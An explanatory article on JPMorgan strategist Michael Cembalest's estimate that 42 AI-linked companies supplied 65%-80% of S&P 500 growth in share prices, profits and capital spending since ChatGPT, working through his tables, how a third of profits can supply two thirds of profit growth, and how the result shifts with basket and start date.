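# JPMorgan's finding that 42 AI companies account for most US stock market gains, profit growth and investment growth since ChatGPT

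## What did JPMorgan find?

Michael Cembalest estimated in *Semiquincententacles* (June 2026) that 42 companies linked to artificial intelligence have accounted for 65%-80% of the growth in the S&P 500's share prices, profits and capital spending since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, the arm of the American bank JPMorgan Chase that manages clients' investments. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States, so by his estimate fewer than one in ten of them account for most of the index's growth. Cembalest worded the claim more loosely, writing that the "AI trade" (buying shares that stand to gain from AI) "has driven 65%-80% of S&P 500 returns, profits and capital spending".

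*Semiquincententacles* is a special edition of Eye on the Market, Cembalest's newsletter for investors. Most of it is about America's hold on world markets at the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, from the dollar's reserve status to the revival of new share listings, rather than AI. Cembalest shows that US companies earn more on their assets than European, Japanese or Chinese ones in almost every major sector (in technology, 15% against roughly 8%). He then qualifies this by conceding that there are signs of "investor exuberance" in AI, and gives the 65%-80% figure for the 42 companies in the same sentence.

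The next page lists the signs. Semiconductor shares had climbed further above their 200-day average than at any time since the dot-com boom. Hedge funds had bought heavily into chip and hardware stocks, and Korean investors were borrowing more to buy shares. Cembalest gives most space to leveraged funds, which promise two or three times the daily move of a share or index. To do this, they must buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall, which amplifies the market's moves. The market impact of such trading by semiconductor funds had grown fivefold since early 2024. The figure is therefore part of a warning, but a fairly mild one, because the introduction names Cembalest's biggest medium-term concerns about US assets as federal debt, inflation, the rule of law and cuts to science, and does not include AI.

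### The index and the three measures

The S&P 500 weights each company by its share price multiplied by the number of shares the public can trade. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, about 5% of its market value was in public hands, so an index of this type would count only that portion.

A company's effect on the index depends on both its weight and the change in its share price. If *w* is a company's share of the index's value at the start and *r* is the percentage change in its share price, the change in the index is the sum of *w* × *r* over all the members. Suppose an index has two members, one worth $900 billion and the other $100 billion. The index rises 90% if only the large company doubles in value, and 10% if only the small one does. If both double, the large company supplies 90% of the growth, even though both grew at the same rate. Size alone can therefore explain part of a finding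 like JPMorgan's. Size also affects what savers own, because an index fund buys the members in proportion to their weights. Chase, the group's consumer bank, noted in *The 'Magnificent Seven' effect* (2026) that people who think they own the whole market through such a fund may own a narrower set of themes than they realise.

"Returns" in Cembalest's sentence means price return, the percentage change in share price excluding dividends. Profit, also called earnings, is a company's revenue minus its costs. Share prices and profits can grow at different rates, because a share price is the profit per share times whatever multiple of that profit investors will pay. In *Smothering Heights* (January 2026), his outlook for 2026, Cembalest calculated that the multiple of expected profits rose only about 3% in 2025, and that profit growth explained the rest of the index's 18% gain.

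Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, such as data centres and the chips inside them. Companies subtract the cost from profit gradually over the assets' lives, whereas US accounting rules make them subtract most research and development spending at once. Cembalest's text mentions only capital spending, but the table behind it adds the two together. Their combined total is 10% of revenue for the median S&P 500 company and 70% for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Accounting for a large share of the growth in this third measure is not necessarily a good sign, because the money has already been spent and may not earn a profit.

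Investors commonly date the AI boom from ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the technology to a mass public. Chase (2026), a market commentary with data from August, uses this starting point and puts 2026 capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, at nearly $791 billion, about four times the level before the boom. Cembalest's hyperscalers are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. He uses the same dividing line elsewhere in the June edition, where he compares US productivity growth before the pandemic with growth since late 2022, and admits that nobody can know the precise reasons for the pickup. Similarly, the total for the 42 companies includes all their share price gains after November 2022, whether or not AI had anything to do with them, so "driven" is too strong a word.

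### The January version and its table

The June sentence revises one that Cembalest published on 1 January 2026. He wrote on the first page of *Smothering Heights* that 42 companies linked to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) had supplied 65%-75% of the S&P 500's returns, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT's release. The title refers to his claim that AI had "smothered the rest of the US equity market". He added that without those 42 stocks, the index would have lagged the markets of Europe, Japan and China.

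Below this he printed a table with data to 22 December 2025, and on the next page the names: 28 direct AI companies, 8 electricity and gas utilities, and 6 makers or installers of capital equipment. In the table, the 42-company basket accounts for 78% of the growth in share prices, 66% of the growth in profits and 71% of the growth in capital spending and research combined. The heading, "Share of changes since November 2022", makes clear what both sentences leave open, that these are shares of the increase since that date and not shares of a total, such as all the profits that the index's members earned last year.

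The 78% figure is outside the 65%-75% range but inside the June range. The basket's share of growth may have risen during the first half of 2026, or Cembalest may have widened the range to cover a number he already had. The June edition doesn't include enough information to tell which. It has no updated table, list of companies or breakdown by measure, and Cembalest does not state whether the 42 companies are the same as in January. His section on concentration covers the ten largest companies' weight in the index, Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue and the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not return to the basket, so anyone who wants to check the June figure has to start from the January table.

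J.P. Morgan published another version of the finding in September 2025, which attributed 75% of returns and 80% of earnings growth to AI companies, according to EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026). Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street* (2026) also reported a different version in October 2026, in which 42 AI stocks accounted for two-thirds of the index's rise since 2024.

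### Returns, earnings and revenues

Some of the confusion about the finding began with the cover of Cembalest's *Smothering Heights*, which lists "earnings, profits and capital spending" where the first page lists "returns, profits and capital spending". Earnings and profits are the same thing, so the cover names profits twice and omits share prices. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the first row of the table is price return. The bank's web page for the outlook, Cembalest's *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (2026), repeats the cover's wording.

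Press reports of the finding have varied in accuracy. The Irish Times, in *A 'metaverse moment' could rattle the AI juggernauts in 2026* (2026), referred only to returns, profits and capital spending. The technology news site The Decoder, in *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*, reported the June figure as a share of the index's "profits, revenues, and investments".

| Where | Range | What it covers |
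|---|---|---|
| Cembalest, January cover | 65%-75% | earnings, profits, capital spending |
| Cembalest, January first page | 65%-75% | returns, profits, capital spending |
| Cembalest, January table | 66%-78% | growth in share prices, in profits, and in capital spending plus research |
| Cembalest, June | 65%-80% | returns, profits, capital spending |
| The Decoder, on the June edition | 65%-80% | profits, revenues, investments |

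Revenue is the money a company receives from customers, before subtracting any costs. The January table has no revenue row, and the June sentence does not mention revenue. Perhaps someone read "returns" as "revenues"; Cembalest discusses the revenues of Nvidia and the AI labs a few pages later, which may have added to the confusion. But a share price can double while sales stay flat, if investors come to expect higher profits later. The S&P 500 also contains retailers, drug distributors and health insurers with enormous sales and thin margins, so the basket's share of revenue growth could well be much lower than its share of profit growth. Cembalest's table does not show whether it is.

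The Decoder's version also shares a weakness with Cembalest's original sentence. A percentage of "the entire index's profits" sounds like a share of total profits, but the January table does not show that the 42 companies earn two-thirds or more of what all 500 earn.

### Which part of the bank

According to the legal notice at the back of *Semiquincententacles*, the views in it are Cembalest's own judgment, may differ from those of other parts of JPMorgan Chase, and are not J.P. Morgan Research. Headlines still tend to attribute the estimate to "J.P. Morgan". Cembalest's interest in concentration follows from the work of his arm of the bank, which manages about $4 trillion for clients and whose Strategic Investment Advisory Group he chairs. In *AI-conscious asset allocation*, Cembalest, Gross and colleagues advise large investors to spread the returns and risks of AI across different kinds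 of asset and to rethink old assumptions about diversification.

JPMorgan Global Research is a separate operation that publishes analysts' forecasts. It released its midyear outlook on 24 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), the same month as Cembalest's special edition, so the two are easy to confuse. Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that the research arm raised its forecast of worldwide AI-related capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, with debt paying for much of it, and judged the boom durable and increasingly profitable. It expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027.

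The research arm's $5.5 trillion is a forecast of AI-related spending worldwide. Cembalest's 65%-80% is a historical figure that covers members of one American index and counts everything the 42 companies spent, not just their spending on AI. His tone also differs from the research arm's, although he draws on the bank's analysts, for instance on the costs of competing AI chips.

J.P. Morgan's wealth management business also publishes an outlook, *Mid-Year Outlook 2026* (2026), with a similar notice that it is not research. Figures vary between the group's publications, so attributing a forecast simply to "JPMorgan" is seldom precise enough. The research arm's June forecast put hyperscaler capital spending at $650 billion for 2026, compared with $791 billion in Chase's August commentary, which used analysts' consensus estimates gathered by Bloomberg. Spending plans may have grown over the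 summer, or the two may count different companies.

### What Cembalest made of it

In January Cembalest described the rally as equal parts technological progress, capital spending and "frenzied speculation", but he did not call AI a bubble. He found valuations less alarming than many analysts did because the technology companies' profit margins were so high. He forecast that 2026 would repeat 2025, with stocks falling 10%-15% at some point as investors took profits and worried about growth, then ending the year higher than they started.

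He wrote that investors should ask what could go wrong when a market is highly concentrated and close to its record high, and that asking what could go right is more useful after the market has fallen.

Cembalest described four risks. The first was that the United States might not generate enough electricity for the data centres. The second and third were that China might build its own advanced chip industry, or move against Taiwan, where the American companies have most of their advanced chips made. The fourth was a "metaverse moment", named after the virtual worlds on which Meta spent billions for little return. The hyperscalers had put $1.3 trillion into capital spending and research since 2022, and the profits might disappoint.

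## How was the figure calculated, and do 42 companies earn most of the profits?

The 42 companies earned about a third of the S&P 500's profits in late 2025, not most of them, by an estimate that anyone can reproduce from the January table. But they accounted for about two thirds of the growth in profits since November 2022.

### The 42 companies

The table lists the companies alphabetically within each of Cembalest's categories.

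| Category | Companies |
|---|---|
| Direct AI (28) | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arista, Broadcom, Cadence Design, CrowdStrike, Dell, Fortinet, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, NXP, Oracle, Palantir, Palo Alto, Qualcomm, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Super Micro Computer, Tesla, Uber |
| AI utilities (8) | Constellation, Entergy, NextEra, NiSource, NRG, Public Service Enterprise, Southern, Vistra |
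| AI capital equipment (6) | Eaton, EMCOR, GE Vernova, Johnson Controls, Quanta, Trane |

"Direct AI" is a broad label. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Qualcomm, Micron, Intel and NXP sell chips, and Cadence sells chip-design software. The four hyperscalers and Oracle run data centres. Dell, HP, Super Micro and Arista make computers and networking equipment, and most of the rest sell business software or computer security. The list is debatable because it also includes Apple, Tesla and Uber, which make most of their money from phones, cars and rides.

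The utilities sell the power that data centres run on. The equipment companies make or install the equipment that supports the chips, such as Eaton's electrical gear, Trane's cooling systems and GE Vernova's gas turbines.

The basket contains only members of the S&P 500, so it leaves out some of the most important companies in AI. Cembalest says the industry's strength rests on Nvidia's chip designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and the chip-printing machines of the Dutch company ASML, but only Nvidia is in the basket. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their success affected the basket only through members that sold to them or owned stakes in them.

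### The January table

The table uses Bloomberg data and is dated 22 December 2025. Cembalest labels the column for the other companies "S&P 500 ex-AI". The three foreign columns cover indices compiled by the firm MSCI.

| | Direct AI | AI utilities | AI capital equipment | All 42 | Other companies | Europe | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth since November 2022** | | | | | | | | |
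| Price return | 195% | 66% | 174% | 190% | 26% | 33% | 59% | 50% |
| Earnings | 159% | 64% | 155% | 153% | 19% | 4% | 52% | 15% |
| Capital spending plus research | 72% | 13% | 20% | 68% | 19% | 28% | 37% | 27% |
| **Share of growth since November 2022** | | | | | | | | |
| Price return | 76% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 78% | 22% | | | |
| Earnings | 63% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 66% | 34% | | | |
| Capital spending plus research | 70% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 71% | 29% | | | |

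The upper half gives growth rates. In a little over three years, the basket's share prices rose 190% and those of the other companies rose 26%, or roughly 42% a year against 8%. The basket's profits grew 153% and the others' grew 19%. Capital spending plus research grew 68% in the basket and 19% elsewhere, a much narrower gap.

The figures for foreign markets support Cembalest's claim that the index would have lagged Europe, Japan and China without the 42 stocks, but only for share prices. Profits at the other American companies grew 19%, more than in Europe (4%) or China (15%) but less than in Japan. European share prices rose 33% while profits barely grew, so investors ended up paying a good deal more for each euro of profit.

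The lower half shows each group's share of the index's total growth. The 28 direct AI companies account for nearly all of the basket's share: 76 of its 78 percentage points in share prices, 63 of 66 in profits and 70 of 71 in capital spending plus research. Cembalest would have reached almost the same finding without the utilities and equipment companies.

The other 14 companies did not do badly, but they contributed little to the index's profit growth. The six equipment companies' share prices rose 174% and their profits 155%, close to the direct AI companies' rates, but they were too small to add much to the index's growth. They supplied only 1.3% of its price growth and 1.5% of its profit growth. The eight utilities supplied slightly more of the profit growth (1.6%), even though their profits grew less than half as fast, because they started with more than twice the equipment companies'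 profits.

### How a third can supply two thirds

In a hypothetical index of two companies, A earns $20 billion a year and B earns $80 billion. Three years later, A earns $50 billion a year and B earns $95 billion.

Their combined profit has risen from $100 billion to $145 billion. A contributed $30 billion of that $45 billion increase, or 67% of the growth. But A earns only $50 billion of the $145 billion total, or 34%, and B earns the other $95 billion.

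Both percentages are correct. One is a share of the $45 billion of new profit, and the other is a share of all $145 billion. The numbers in this example are invented, but their proportions are close to the real ones.

In general, let *w* be the basket's share of the total at the start, *gA* the basket's growth rate and *gN* the growth rate of the other companies. The basket's share of growth, *s*, is then

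*s* = *w*·*gA* / (*w*·*gA* + (1 − *w*)·*gN*)

The top of the fraction is the basket's gain as a share of the index's starting total, and the bottom is the whole index's gain as a share of the same total. For company A, *w* is 0.20 and *gA* is 1.50, so A added 0.30. Company B started with 0.80 of the total and grew 18.75%, so it added 0.15. Dividing A's 0.30 by the combined gain of 0.45 gives 67% again.

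The result therefore depends on how large the basket was at the start, how fast it grew, and how fast all other companies grew. If all companies grow at the same rate, the basket's share of growth equals its starting share. A high share of growth can come from slow growth elsewhere as well as fast growth in the basket. If the other companies' profits had grown 30% since 2022 instead of 19%, the 42 companies would have supplied about 55% of the growth in profits rather than 66%, even though their own profits would have been the same.

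A share of growth can exceed 100%. If company B's profit had fallen from $80 billion to $75 billion while A's still rose by $30 billion, the combined increase would be $25 billion, and A would have supplied 120% of it. A's share of total profits would still be below 100%, because B also made a profit, so the two kinds of share should be kept separate.

### Working backwards from the table

The January table gives *s*, *gA* and *gN* for each measure, but not *w*, the basket's starting share. Because *w* is the only unknown in the formula, readers can solve for it.

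The other companies' share of growth is 1 − *s*, and it has the same denominator as the basket's. Dividing one share by the other makes the denominator disappear:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*gA* / *gN*]

Moving the growth rates to the other side gives

*w* / (1 − *w*) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*gN* / *gA*]

For profits, *s* / (1 − *s*) is 66 / 34, or 1.94, and *gN* / *gA* is 19 / 153, or 0.124. Their product is 0.241, so in November 2022 the 42 companies earned about 24 cents for every dollar the other companies earned, or 19% of total profits (0.241 / 1.241).

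Applying each group's growth rate through December 2025 turns the basket's 24.1 cents into 61 cents (0.241 × 2.53) and the other companies' dollar into $1.19. The basket then earns 61 cents of the combined $1.80, or 34%.

The same steps for the other two measures give the following estimates.

| Measure | Share of growth (Cembalest) | Estimated share of the total, November 2022 | Estimated share of the total, December 2025 |
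|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices / market value | 78% | 33% | 53% |
| Profits | 66% | 19% | 34% |
| Capital spending plus research | 71% | 41% | 49% |

These estimates use rounded figures. A printed 19% could be anything from 18.5% to 19.5%, but using the extremes of the rounding ranges changes most of the estimates by only about one percentage point either way.

Relative to the basket's estimated starting shares, the 66% for profit growth is arguably the most impressive of the three published figures, though it is the lowest. The basket already accounted for about 41% of capital spending and research before ChatGPT, so it would have supplied 41% of the growth in that spending if it had grown only as fast as other companies, and it supplied 71%. At the same pace as other companies, it would have supplied only 19% of the growth in profits, and it supplied nearly three and a half times that.

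### Are the estimates right?

The method assumes that Cembalest calculated shares of growth in the usual way, by adding up the companies in each group so that larger ones count for more. The figures in his table suggest that he did. Averaging the three categories by number of companies gives a price return of about 167% for the basket, while weighting them by estimated market value gives 191%, almost exactly the 190% in the table. The same test on profits gives 140% when the categories are weighted by number of companies and 153% when they are weighted by size, and the table has 153%.

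The market value result can be checked against a figure outside the table. Two pages later, Cembalest writes that the 28 direct AI companies represent 50% of the index's market value. Solving for each category separately gives 51% for those companies and a little under 1% each for the utilities and equipment categories. Rounding could explain the one-point difference.

The 34% for profits has no such check, and it depends on details the table doesn't state, such as whether "earnings" are those of the past year or analysts' forecasts. Companies also join and leave the index. If he used the members of December 2025 throughout, the growth rates include gains that some companies made before they joined, and the estimates for 2022 cover those members rather than the companies in the index at the time. Changes in the number of shares can also cause errors, because when a company buys back its own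 shares, its share price can rise faster than its market value. These problems are unlikely to raise the basket's share of profits from a third to more than half. Given the table's growth rates, the basket would have needed about 79% of profit growth to earn half of all profits in December 2025, well above the 66% in the table.

If the 42 companies' profits fell by half and nothing else changed, the index's total profits would fall by about 17%. Someone who mistook the 66% for the companies' share of total profits would expect a 33% fall.

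### Market value, profits and spending compared

By these estimates, the basket accounted for 53% of the index's market value in December 2025 but only 34% of its profits. Investors were therefore paying about 2.2 times as much for a dollar of the basket's profit as for a dollar of the other companies'. Most of this premium existed before ChatGPT, since the November 2022 estimates (33% of market value and 19% of profits) imply that investors were already paying about twice as much.

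The basket's profits rose 153% and its share prices rose 190%. If investors had kept paying the same multiple of profits, its share prices would also have risen 153%. Instead, the multiple rose by about 15%, compared with about 6% for the other companies. Higher valuations therefore added to the basket's gains, but profit growth accounted for most of them, at least over this period and on whichever definition of earnings Cembalest used.

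By December 2025, the 42 companies' profits had risen 153%, while their combined capital and research spending had risen 68%. Spending grew more slowly partly because it includes research budgets that were already very large in 2022. Profits also grew faster because much of the cost of the new data centres had not yet been deducted from them.

Cembalest puts the 28 direct AI companies at just 5% of the index's net debt, which is what companies owe minus the cash they hold. These 28 companies' share of the index can therefore be half, a third or a twentieth, depending on the measure.

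### Newer figures

The most recent direct figure is from the market analyst Jim Bianco, whose *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) put 41 AI-related companies at 48.68% of the index's market value in October 2026. His classification is based on Cembalest's but has 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four capital equipment companies. The ten largest companies in the index, AI-related or not, made up about 40% of it in June.

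Bianco's figure is about four points below the December estimate of 53%. Share prices have moved since then, and some of the biggest companies in the basket have lost ground. Cembalest (2026) reported in *Rear Window*, his 1 September edition, that the hyperscalers had underperformed the index so far in 2026, and that semiconductor stocks had begun to sell off almost immediately after his June warning about them. The slightly different list can't be the main reason for the gap, because all six of Cembalest's equipment companies together made up less than 1% of the index, so dropping two of them would barely change the total.

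But falling share prices are a doubtful explanation for the gap. MacroBusiness' *Stocks blow off the froth* (2025), crediting JPMorgan and Bianco, put AI stocks at 48% of the index in November 2025, only weeks before Cembalest put 28 companies alone at 50%. Perhaps one calculation counts all of a company's shares and the other only those that the public can trade, which would make a difference where founders still own large blocks. The sources agree on "about half", and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

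There is no equally direct update for profits. Bianco gives no profit share. Cembalest was still tracking a basket of 42 American AI stocks in September, but he did not publish new figures for its share of growth. The material he did publish suggests that the December estimates for profits and spending are both out of date.

According to Cembalest, the hyperscalers' combined capital and research spending rose from $460 billion in 2024 to $870 billion over the 12 months before his September edition. The basket's share of the index's total for this spending is therefore probably above the estimated 49% by now, unless the other companies have increased theirs at a similar pace.

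Cembalest wrote that profit growth had become broader than in 2024 and 2025, when AI was the main driver. If the other companies are catching up, the basket's share of profit growth should fall, and its share of total profits should rise more slowly or stop rising. But he also noted that an unusually large part of the index's profits came from increases in the value of stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, which accounting rules let companies book as profit without selling the stakes. Those gains would push the basket's share up.

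The J.P. Morgan Private Bank commentary *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) put the index's year-over-year profit growth at nearly 52% in the latest earnings season, or about 32% without one-time investment gains at two of its largest members. Revenue grew 16%.

A rough calculation shows how much one-time investment gains could raise the basket's share of profits. If the index earned $100 a year earlier, a third of it from the basket, it now earns $152, including $20 of these gains. The calculation assumes that both companies with the gains belong to the basket, which is very likely given who the labs' big shareholders are, and that all other profits grew 32% both inside and outside the basket. The basket then earns $44 from its ordinary business plus the $20, or $64 in total. Its share of the index's profits rises from 33% to 42%, although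 its ordinary profits grew no faster than those of other companies. The $20 would disappear in a year when the labs' valuations stayed flat.

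## Does the result depend on the companies and dates chosen?

The choice of companies and dates changes the exact percentages, sometimes by 20 points, but the broad finding mostly holds. In three versions of the analysis from J.P. Morgan's asset managers, AI companies' share of the index's profit growth ranges from 58% to 80%, and their share of growth in capital spending and research ranges from 71% to 92%. With most other sensible lists of companies, a small group of technology companies still accounts for more than half of the growth, as long as the period is a few years rather than a few months.

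### Three versions from the same bank

Cembalest (2025) wrote in *The Blob* in September that AI-related stocks had accounted for 75% of the index's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its capital spending growth since ChatGPT's launch. His table covered 41 companies, but the 75% and 90% figures are for the 29 direct AI companies alone. Including the utilities and equipment companies, as he did in January, raises those figures to 77% and 92%.

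The October 2026 version measures from January 2024. Mon Guide Finance took its figures from a J.P. Morgan Asset Management analysis dated 7 October. In *Eye on the Market* the next day, Cembalest wrote that his clients' worries included the "elevated share" of market returns and growth attributable to AI.

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the basket | 41 | 42 | 42 |
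| Growth counted from | November 2022 | November 2022 | January 2024 |
| Share of growth in share prices | 77% | 78% | 67% |
| Share of growth in profits | 80% | 66% | 58% |
| Share of growth in capital spending plus research | 92% | 71% | 81% |

Between September and January, the 42 companies' share of price growth hardly changed, but their share of profit growth fell 14 points and their share of spending growth fell 21 points. Both sets of figures count capital spending plus research and development, so a change in definition doesn't explain the fall in the spending share. The September text mentions only capital spending, but its table adds the two together.

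The change of membership doesn't explain the fall in the basket's share of profit growth either. Cembalest dropped Digital Realty, which owns data centres, and added GE Vernova and EMCOR. This raised the equipment category's profit growth from 58% to 155%, but raised its share of the index's profit growth only from 0.8% to 1.5%. The new members therefore pushed the basket's total share up slightly.

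The difference comes from the growth figures for the other companies. In September, their profits had grown 9% since November 2022 and their capital and research spending had grown 4%. In January, both figures were 19%. Using the other companies' September growth rates in the January calculation gives the AI companies 80% of profit growth and 92% of spending growth again, so this revision alone accounts for the fall.

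Some 460 companies probably didn't change that much in three months. If the figures cover the past 12 months of spending, the newest quarter would have had to be more than 50% larger than the one it replaced. More likely, Cembalest changed his data or method, or compared single quarters, which vary a lot. The eight utilities are a useful check because they are the same in both tables. Their price gain was 65% in September and 66% in January, but their profit growth rose from 15% to 64%. Power companies' reported profits can swing sharply from one quarter to the next, so this isn't conclusive, but it is another reason to treat the two profit figures as different measurements.

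The September table also has a row for operating profit (profit before interest and tax), which Cembalest left out in January. The 41 companies supplied 63% of the growth in operating profit, compared with 80% of the growth in earnings over the same period, so the result depends on which common definition of profit is used. Higher interest rates may explain part of the gap, since the direct AI companies owe little of the index's net debt.

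### Starting in 2024 instead of 2022

November 2022 was a low starting point for many of the companies in the basket, as large technology shares had fallen heavily that year. Amazon made a net loss in 2022 and a profit of about $30 billion in 2023. Meta's profit rose by about two thirds in 2023 after a slump in advertising. A count from January 2024 leaves out most of that recovery. The later start has the opposite effect on spending, because most of the data-centre boom came after that date.

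The October version also ends nine months later than the January one, which explains some of the fall in the basket's share of price growth. The index was at about 4,080 at the end of November 2022, 4,770 at the end of 2023 and 7,820 in early October 2026, so about four fifths of its gain came after the start of 2024. Even if the basket accounted for all of the gain before 2024 and 67% of the gain after, its share of the whole gain since ChatGPT would be about 73%, still below January's 78%. If Cembalest used the same method both times, the basket's share has fallen since January from either start date.

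An outside calculation supports a figure in the low seventies. Bianco, using 41 companies, found that AI stocks supplied 70% of the increase in the index's market value between ChatGPT's launch and the end of May 2026, according to the investor-education company MoneyShow. He measured market value rather than price return, so his result wouldn't exactly match JPMorgan's even if both used the same companies.

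### Which companies belong?

According to a footnote in the September edition, Cembalest's list came from studies by a J.P. Morgan strategy team and the firm Empirical Research of earnings transcripts, the records of companies' calls with investors. This method selects companies that discuss AI a lot, whatever their share prices, so the list includes some that have done badly and that anyone picking winners for effect would have left out. Cembalest wrote that Intel was "decidedly NOT" a reason for the basket's gains, as its profits and market value had both declined since ChatGPT's launch. The basket also includes the software companies Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose weakness Otto (2026), in *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update*, called one of the most dramatic market moves around AI.

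The stronger objection is that the basket includes Apple, Tesla, Uber and IBM, which earn much of their profit outside AI. Based on approximate market values, Apple gained about $1.6 trillion between November 2022 and December 2025, Tesla about $1 trillion, and Uber and IBM about $0.25 trillion together. These gains add up to about 11% of the roughly $25 trillion that the whole index gained. Removing all four companies would cut the basket's share of price growth substantially, from 78% to about 67%, but the remaining 38 would still account for most of the growth.

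The basket also omits Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which are in the index and make the machines that chip factories use. Including them would add one or two percentage points. Seagate, which Otto names among the strongest large AI stocks of 2026, is missing too.

Nine of the 42 companies joined the S&P 500 after November 2022: Palo Alto and Uber in 2023, then Super Micro, GE Vernova, Vistra, CrowdStrike, Palantir and Dell in 2024, and EMCOR in 2025. Index funds buy a company's shares when it joins, often after the price has risen a long way. Super Micro's shares rose more than tenfold between ChatGPT's launch and the company's admission in March 2024, then lost more than half their value by December 2025, so index investors lost money on a stock that rose sharply over the whole period.

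Cembalest may have counted such early gains. The growth rates and shares in the January table imply that the companies' share prices rose about 80% in total, but the S&P 500 itself rose about 69% between 30 November 2022 and 22 December 2025. Counting from 1 November would also close most of the gap, because the index rose about 6% that month.

Either way, the effect on the basket's share is small. Palantir, the largest of the nine, was worth about a tenth as much as Nvidia, and the gains the nine made before joining probably come to 1% or 2% of the index's total increase. Using current members also leaves out companies that shrank and dropped out of the index. Most of those would have been outside the basket, so excluding them makes the other companies' performance look better and the basket's share a little smaller.

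### Other baskets

The cleanest alternative is the index's long-standing information technology sector, which wasn't defined with AI in mind. The sector had risen 158% since ChatGPT's launch, according to J.P. Morgan's review of third-quarter 2025 earnings. It made up about 26% of the index at the start, so it would have supplied about 60% of the index's gain. The sector excludes Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tesla. Adding the first three would bring the total close to Cembalest's figure without any judgement about which companies are AI companies.

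Another JPMorgan list has fewer companies but is the basis for a stronger claim. MacroBusiness' *AI bubble builds* (2025) quotes a market newsletter, which credits JPMorgan, as saying that about 30 AI stocks made up 43% of the index's market value and had driven "almost all of the returns" since November 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Cembalest's table from the same month, where companies outside a larger group supplied 23% of the price growth, though "almost all" may just be loose wording.

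JPMorgan also tracks 55 companies in the AI supply chain. Mon Guide Finance reported that their trailing 12-month profits had more than quadrupled since March 2023, while those of the 42-company basket had grown about two and a half times by December 2025. The end dates differ, and the types of companies presumably do too, since a supply-chain list has less reason to include phone makers and software companies.

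The AI Monitor from S&P Global, a financial data company, covers 58 companies. For large companies, its compilers count only the revenue they consider exposed to AI, such as that of a cloud division, so they don't credit AI with Amazon's revenue from parcels. For some smaller companies, they count all revenue. They expect AI-exposed revenue to rise from $468 billion in 2023 to $1.354 trillion in 2026, and attribute most of the growth to the ten largest companies. Otto warns that AI and conventional services are too intertwined for the figures to be exact. The monitor also doesn't give a share of the S&P 500's growth, because some of the 58 companies are too small to be in the index.

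The returns in the AI Monitor depend on how its companies are weighted. In the first seven months of 2026, they returned more when weighted equally than when weighted by market value, because only three of the ten companies with the largest AI-exposed revenue beat the index by a wide margin. In 2025, the largest companies led.

The "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) are the most familiar group, but they are an increasingly poor measure of AI's contribution to the market. They worked well enough in 2025, when seven AI-oriented stocks supplied over half of the index's gains, according to an RBC Wealth Management estimate cited by EconoFact. In the first half of 2026, however, the Magnificent Seven returned -1%, while AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100% and the index returned 9%, according to the fund manager Vanguard. Someone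 using the Seven would conclude that AI had contributed nothing to the index's rise. MoneyShow reported that Bianco's 41 companies contributed 7.6 of the 8.9 percentage points that the index gained up to the end of May.

Investment managers are starting to abandon the "Magnificent Seven" as a category. Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* recommends separate baskets for companies that build AI infrastructure, deploy AI, adopt it or face disruption from it, because each group carries different risks. This is sensible for choosing investments, but dividing the market more finely also makes it easier to find some group that accounts for most of the gains.

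### Hindsight

In almost any period, a small number of companies produce most of the stock market's gains. The study usually used for comparison is *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) by Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University. It measured how much wealth about 25,000 companies listed in the United States between 1926 and 2016 had created for shareholders, beyond what short-term government debt would have earned them. The best 4% of companies accounted for the entire net gain, and 90 companies accounted for half of it. The other 96% together did no better than the government debt.

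His later study, *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets* (2020), extended the data to 2019 and found that the concentration had increased. Five companies produced 22% of the net wealth created from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

By this standard, it isn't surprising that 8% of the companies in the index accounted for 78% of its price growth. But Bessembinder ranked companies by their results, and his main figures cover 90 years, long enough for compounding to put the best companies far ahead. The 42-company basket covers three years and includes some failures. A list of the 42 largest contributors, chosen in hindsight in December 2025, would have accounted for a larger share than Cembalest's list.

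A fair placebo test would repeat his exercise where there was no AI boom. One version would draw thousands of random groups of companies from the index, each starting with about a third of the index's market value, as the 42 companies did. The average group would supply about a third of the growth, and the test would count how often a group reached 78%. But this wouldn't correct for choosing the AI theme in hindsight. For that, a researcher would need to pick an earlier year, such as 2012 or 2017, use that year's earnings transcripts to list the companies linked to the most fashionable topic (perhaps mobile phones or cloud computing), and measure their share of growth over the next three years.

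In the podcast that accompanied the September edition, Cembalest called the concentration "by far the highest" he had ever seen. He said technology stocks also dominated price gains at the end of the 1990s, but their share of profits and capital spending was nowhere near as high. If he is right, the profit figure is more unusual than the price figure, but he has made the comparison only verbally and gave no numbers for the 1990s.

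One test avoids hindsight by taking the list as published in September 2025 and measuring how the companies did afterwards. Bianco uses a version with the same number of companies in each category. In his figures, they contributed 7.6 points of the index's 8.9-point gain in the first five months of 2026, or 85%, while making up about half of its value.

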